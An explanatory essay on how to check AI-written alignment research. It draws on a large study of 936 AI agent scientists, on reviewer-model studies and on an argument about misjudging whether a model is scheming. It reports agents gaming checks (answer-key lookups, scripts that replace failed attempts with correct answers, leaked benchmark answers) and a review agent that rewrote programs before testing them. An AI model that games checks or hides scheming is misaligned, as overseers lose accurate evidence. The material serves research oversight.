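Much of the evidence comes from *A Society of AI Scientists*, a study that Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and 41 co-authors released in November 2026. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes it in detail. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. People chose the topics and set the budgets but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. Most of the studies trained or examined open-weight language models with at most 14 billion parameters. They are therefore more like the deception experiment than physics or chemistry research is, although most were not about alignment.

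The agents followed several norms of error correction well. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 such corrections, often within hours, though this count excludes errors nobody noticed. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to their source files. When agents recalculated headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. Null results earned the same credit as positive ones, and other agents cited them just as often.

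The agents were much worse at interpreting their numbers. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Giving credit for null results removes a reason to hide them, but an agent can report one openly and still misread it. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case, they plotted thousands of error messages from an overused service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

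### Reading the draft or running the code

In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal that handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. Its referees, who read only the text, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

The corrected drafts disclosed the limitation, so the referees may have been right that it existed. But the journal's editor, also an agent, needed to know which drafts were hiding something, and wrote that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". An objection was (11 ÷ 16) ÷ (10 ÷ 16) = 1.1 times as likely for a draft that hid a flaw as for a corrected one. If half of all drafts hide a flaw, an objection raises the probability that a draft hides one from 50% to about 52%.

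When a credit outage stopped the referees' work, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it found a serious fault in each. In one, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, a prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Within 100 seconds of the editor posting a warning, another agent audited its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant. The agent could have made the same check before submitting. A team can keep a list of faults it has found before and have the assistant check its own work for each one.

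A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. These tests showed that 77 of the 156 major criticisms invalidated a paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The text-only referees were therefore good at suggesting what to test. Rejecting a paper for every major criticism would have been wrong about half the time, and ignoring the minor ones would have missed 24 of the 101 criticisms that invalidated a main conclusion. Several criticisms may concern the same paper, so these figures don't mean that half the papers were wrong.

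These results are compatible with the audits that reproduced every number. An audit repeats the original calculation, while testing a criticism usually requires a different one. For example, a referee reviewing the deception experiment might object that the new recipe only teaches the model to evade questions. Rescoring the saved answers would confirm that 20.4% of them are deceptive, but someone would have to count the evasive answers to test the objection.

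Luo and colleagues found a similar gap with their auditor, which did little better than guessing until it had the logs and code. But permission to run code is not enough by itself. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent with that permission accepted none of 157 faulty programs, but it also rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, all of which ended in rejection. In 168 of those, it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. It ran the original program once. The agent was therefore running code to act on a verdict it had already reached. A harness can prevent this by accepting a criticism only if a script demonstrates the fault on the author's unmodified files.

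Scores from judges that see only a paper's text need similar caution. Two Gemini models compared 202 of the society's papers with matched human preprints and rated the agents' papers 2.08 points higher on a ten-point scale for how well their claims fitted the evidence. But the agents' journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. The two sets of papers differ, and the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replication. Still, a judge that can't open the files can only rate how careful a paper sounds. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) gives an older example. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a submission "technically flawless", while a human reviewer suspected that its authors had left some experiments unfinished or shown only the positive results.

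### Whether a different model helps

A model from another developer has had different training, so it might notice errors that the author's own model would miss. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors in total. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 64 of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85. Song's results also suggest opening a new session for a second review, because asking the model to review its work again in the same session gave the worst results of the ten methods tested.

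The gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The results also depended heavily on luck. Three rounds of review by the same model found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the comparison used the best two. The mixed pair still missed 65 of the 150 errors.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, show how much the reviewer's ability matters. They had two models write solutions to 116 programming problems and then had each model review its own drafts and the other's, without running any code. The table gives the share of final programs that passed the tests:

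| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed 3 programs and broke 13. A weaker reviewer could do this damage because reviewers were allowed to rewrite the drafts. If the reviewer can only report problems, the author can check each report before changing anything.

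A reviewer also needs enough information to recognise a mistake. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 programs, half of them correct and half based on a wrong assumption. The lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. None of the ten was reliable enough to be the check, at least with the information they had. Pairing a lenient reviewer with a strict one wouldn't solve this, because neither kind was good at telling correct programs from wrong ones.

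#### Shared blind spots

Agreement between reviewers is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measure this by converting a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Among ten open-weight judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at about 92% each, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they counted as only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as three independent judges would.

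Using a reviewer model from a different developer may not help much. In the same experiment, errors were about as correlated between models from different developers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers older models, found stronger correlation among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models in general. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of AI judge. Some of this correlation may come from items on which human raters also disagree.

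Adding weaker models to the panel doesn't solve the problem either. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five open-weight ones and got 3.8 effective judges, but the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models alone. The effective number of judges measures how much evidence the votes contain and does not predict the majority's accuracy.

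In the deception experiment, a second judge may agree with the first because both misread the same skilful lies. Before treating their agreement as confirmation, the team should have people label a sample of answers, then count how often both judges get the same answer wrong.

#### A reviewer with the records

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes five studies on environmental questions carried out by an OpenAI agent. A different model, Claude Opus 5.5, had access to the files and reviewed each study in 20 to 73 minutes. It reran the analysis from the saved records and reproduced the reported numbers every time. The main faults were in the interpretation. One abstract led with the largest of four estimates. In another study, satellite data appeared to improve the matching of wetlands, but scrambled data improved it about as much. The agent had written a rule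 for this situation before seeing the results, and the draft ignored it. After the review, the agent reported that it had not established any benefit from the satellite data.

This is good evidence that an AI reviewer can find errors of inference when it can see the plan and the controls. Fujimura had no reviewer from the same model family for comparison, so access to the records may matter more than the choice of model. The author agent accepted all 40 criticisms at least in part. Two other AI models reviewed the final versions but saw only the papers. Some of the changes may have been wrong, since nobody checked them against the records.

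Separate reviewers can also share assumptions that come from the project rather than the model. Torres (2026) summarises the experience of a team in a protein design competition in *No. 036* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*. The team found that a separate reviewing agent helped but did not guarantee correct results, because the agents shared assumptions. If an alignment experiment's plan defines deception badly, every reviewer who starts from the plan may accept the definition.

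### How honest research could mislead a company

Bowkis and colleagues extend this worry from a single report to a whole research programme. They imagine a company that uses its current AI agents to do alignment research on the next, more capable model. The research leads to an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that the new model is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if none of the research agents is scheming.

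The argument begins with tasks that are hard to supervise. Some research tasks have clear criteria, such as proving a theorem. Others are hard to define but easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. The tasks that are hard to supervise have no clear criteria, and people's judgment about them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a deception test shows about a more capable model in real use, since nobody can safely put that model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens.

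Errors in alignment experiments co-authored by AI assistants may be harder to find than errors in human research. Training that rewards human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under study that it is being tested. Agents also produce more work than people can read closely, and later work may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

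The next difficulty is combining the evidence. Suppose the company starts with a 20% probability that the new model is scheming. It runs ten tests that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. The new model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.02%.

Now suppose all ten tests rest on the same assumption, such as that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance this assumption is false, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. The probability then falls only to about 2.5%, which is a hundred times higher, even though every test was done correctly. Another thousand tests of the same kind would lower it only to about 2.4%.

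Scientists can often correct such errors later. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But a company may deploy its model before anyone corrects the errors, so Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents must do these difficult tasks well the first time.

#### The reply that many failures can be measured

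Much of alignment research is easier to check than this. Anthropic chose to automate work on failures such as deception and sycophancy partly because researchers can measure success with proxies. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith compares empirical alignment research to normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and expects conceptual work to be harder. Carlsmith adds that automating the empirical work could help with the conceptual work. *takes on automating alignment* recommends giving models alignment tasks with a metric, because models do best when they can measure their progress.

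The reply is convincing about the measurement in the deception experiment. People can label the answers, other teams can repeat the training, and testing on new questions can show whether the drop in deception was luck. If the model still deceives users after release, the company can notice and correct its mistake, provided the harm is small and visible.

Someone still has to judge what a metric leaves out. If Tang and Khanna had measured only deception, for example, they would have missed that one of their methods made the model reveal secrets. The reply is also weakest for the claim that most concerns Bowkis and colleagues, that a more capable model is not scheming. A scheming model might behave well on every available measure, and a company that deploys one may not be able to correct the mistake.

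#### How well the evidence supports the argument

The part about correlated evidence has the most support. AI judges share errors, and agents that work separately often choose the same approach. Anthropic reports that 98% of the methods proposed in its automated search for ways to reduce sycophancy used one published technique. Fujimura's five runs had no access to one another, yet all five considered the same set of satellite data and four used it. Fujimura may have encouraged this by asking for recent technology with public data, but instructions shared across a research programme would have the same effect.

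The claim that errors in AI research are harder to find than errors in human research has less support. Most of the errors found so far left evidence in the files, such as a missing run or an answer key in the code. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, but expect this to change as agents take on harder tasks. The known errors are also a biased sample, because they include only those somebody caught. Comparing how often reviewers miss planted errors in human and AI research would test the claim more directly.

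Readers could also give less weight to all AI-generated research. This would make false confidence less likely, but it would waste much of the work and wouldn't identify which results share an assumption. To reduce the second problem, a team can list the main assumptions behind each result and treat results that share one as a group.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for the difficult tasks. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over. The other is scalable oversight, which breaks a hard judgment into parts people can assess. They consider both unsolved, because nobody can easily confirm that the skill carried over, and existing oversight methods don't recombine correlated evidence properly.

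They also suggest an experiment in which an agent hides errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them. A research team could do this on a small scale by planting an error in a copy of the deception report and giving the copy to its usual reviewers. A few such tests would show which kinds of error the reviewers miss.

### What the human co-author has to do

A human co-author can't repeat all of the assistant's work, and much of the checking is better left to software. The co-author should still choose the question, look at the data, test a sample of the work and judge the conclusion.

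Choosing the question partly means deciding what is worth knowing. Maier reports that in Ahmad and colleagues' study, 90% of human papers on one topic introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark or similar contribution, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. People also influence the question without meaning to. While Fujimura's system was being developed, a revision to the instructions removed the assigned field and added one sentence. The agent then moved from computer science to social problems, which were the subject of 14 of its next 15 ideas. In the deception experiment, a person should decide what counts as deception, how large a drop would matter and what harm the training might cause.

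Reading raw outputs reveals faults that do not show in a table of rates. If the scoring is wrong for 10% of the new recipe's answers, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The reader should judge each answer before seeing which recipe produced it or what verdict the AI judge gave. The original records matter too. In Song's study, an audit of the reviews found that 92% of the findings in one set appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that these findings were the reviewing model's unedited output, and excluded the set.

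Rerunning everything is often too expensive, so once the assistant has finished, the co-author should choose what to rerun. If the report misstates one of the six training runs, repeating one run at random has only a one-in-six chance of catching the error. Rescoring the saved answers from all six is much cheaper and should come first. Retraining one model then tests whether the recorded code and settings produce a similar result. The team should decide beforehand how close the original and repeated results must be.

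The human co-author should personally trace the few numbers that readers will remember, which in this case are the two deception rates and the difference between them. Software can check the rest. An AI assistant can help by finding the relevant files, as long as the person opens them. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), audit agents located exact implementations in the code, reproduced results and looked for leaked test data.

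To judge the inference, the co-author should write down other explanations for the result before reading the assistant's discussion. The new model might evade more often, refuse more harmless questions or recognise the style of the test. For each explanation, the records should contain a result that counts against it. If they don't, the team can run another test or limit the claim. Adding a caveat is quicker, but it doesn't make the test stronger, as in the shadow evaluations.

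Somebody has to take responsibility for the report. GenRxiv, an archive for AI-generated research, lists only people as authors and requires them to have reviewed the work and checked its accuracy. Before signing, each co-author should be able to explain details such as how the script handles garbled replies.

#### If there are only two hours

One way to divide the time for the deception experiment is to start the slow jobs first and leave the most time for errors that software tends to miss. Nobody has tested this order.

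| Time | Task | When to stop and send the report back |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Start rescoring all the saved answers, and start retraining one run chosen at random | The code doesn't run from a clean copy |
| 10 minutes | Compare the locked plan with the report's main conclusion | The report answers a different question or ignores a failed criterion |
| 5 minutes | Compare the number of runs in the log with the number in the report | The report leaves out runs |
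| 10 minutes | Trace the two rates and their difference | A number comes from the wrong run |
| 30 minutes | Read 30 answers from each recipe without seeing the labels | The judge treats the two recipes differently |
| 20 minutes | Read the code that selects the training data and scores the answers | Test questions appear in the training data, or the script drops replies |
| 35 minutes | List other explanations and test the most likely one on the saved answers | Another explanation fits equally well |
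| 5 minutes | Check the rescored results and write down what remains unchecked | The new rates differ from the reported ones |

The retraining may finish the next day, and the co-author should wait for it before approving the report. If the co-author has only half an hour, the first four tasks are still worth doing, but the report should remain an internal draft because nobody will have looked at the answers or tested the interpretation.

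If an assistant produces 20 reports a week, this kind of review would take 40 hours. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes agents that produced more work within a few weeks than its authors could review in months. It also cites a survey in which 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time they saved checking its output. A team with ten hours a week for review can approve about five reports like this one, and the assistant's other results should stay in the log as unreviewed hypotheses.
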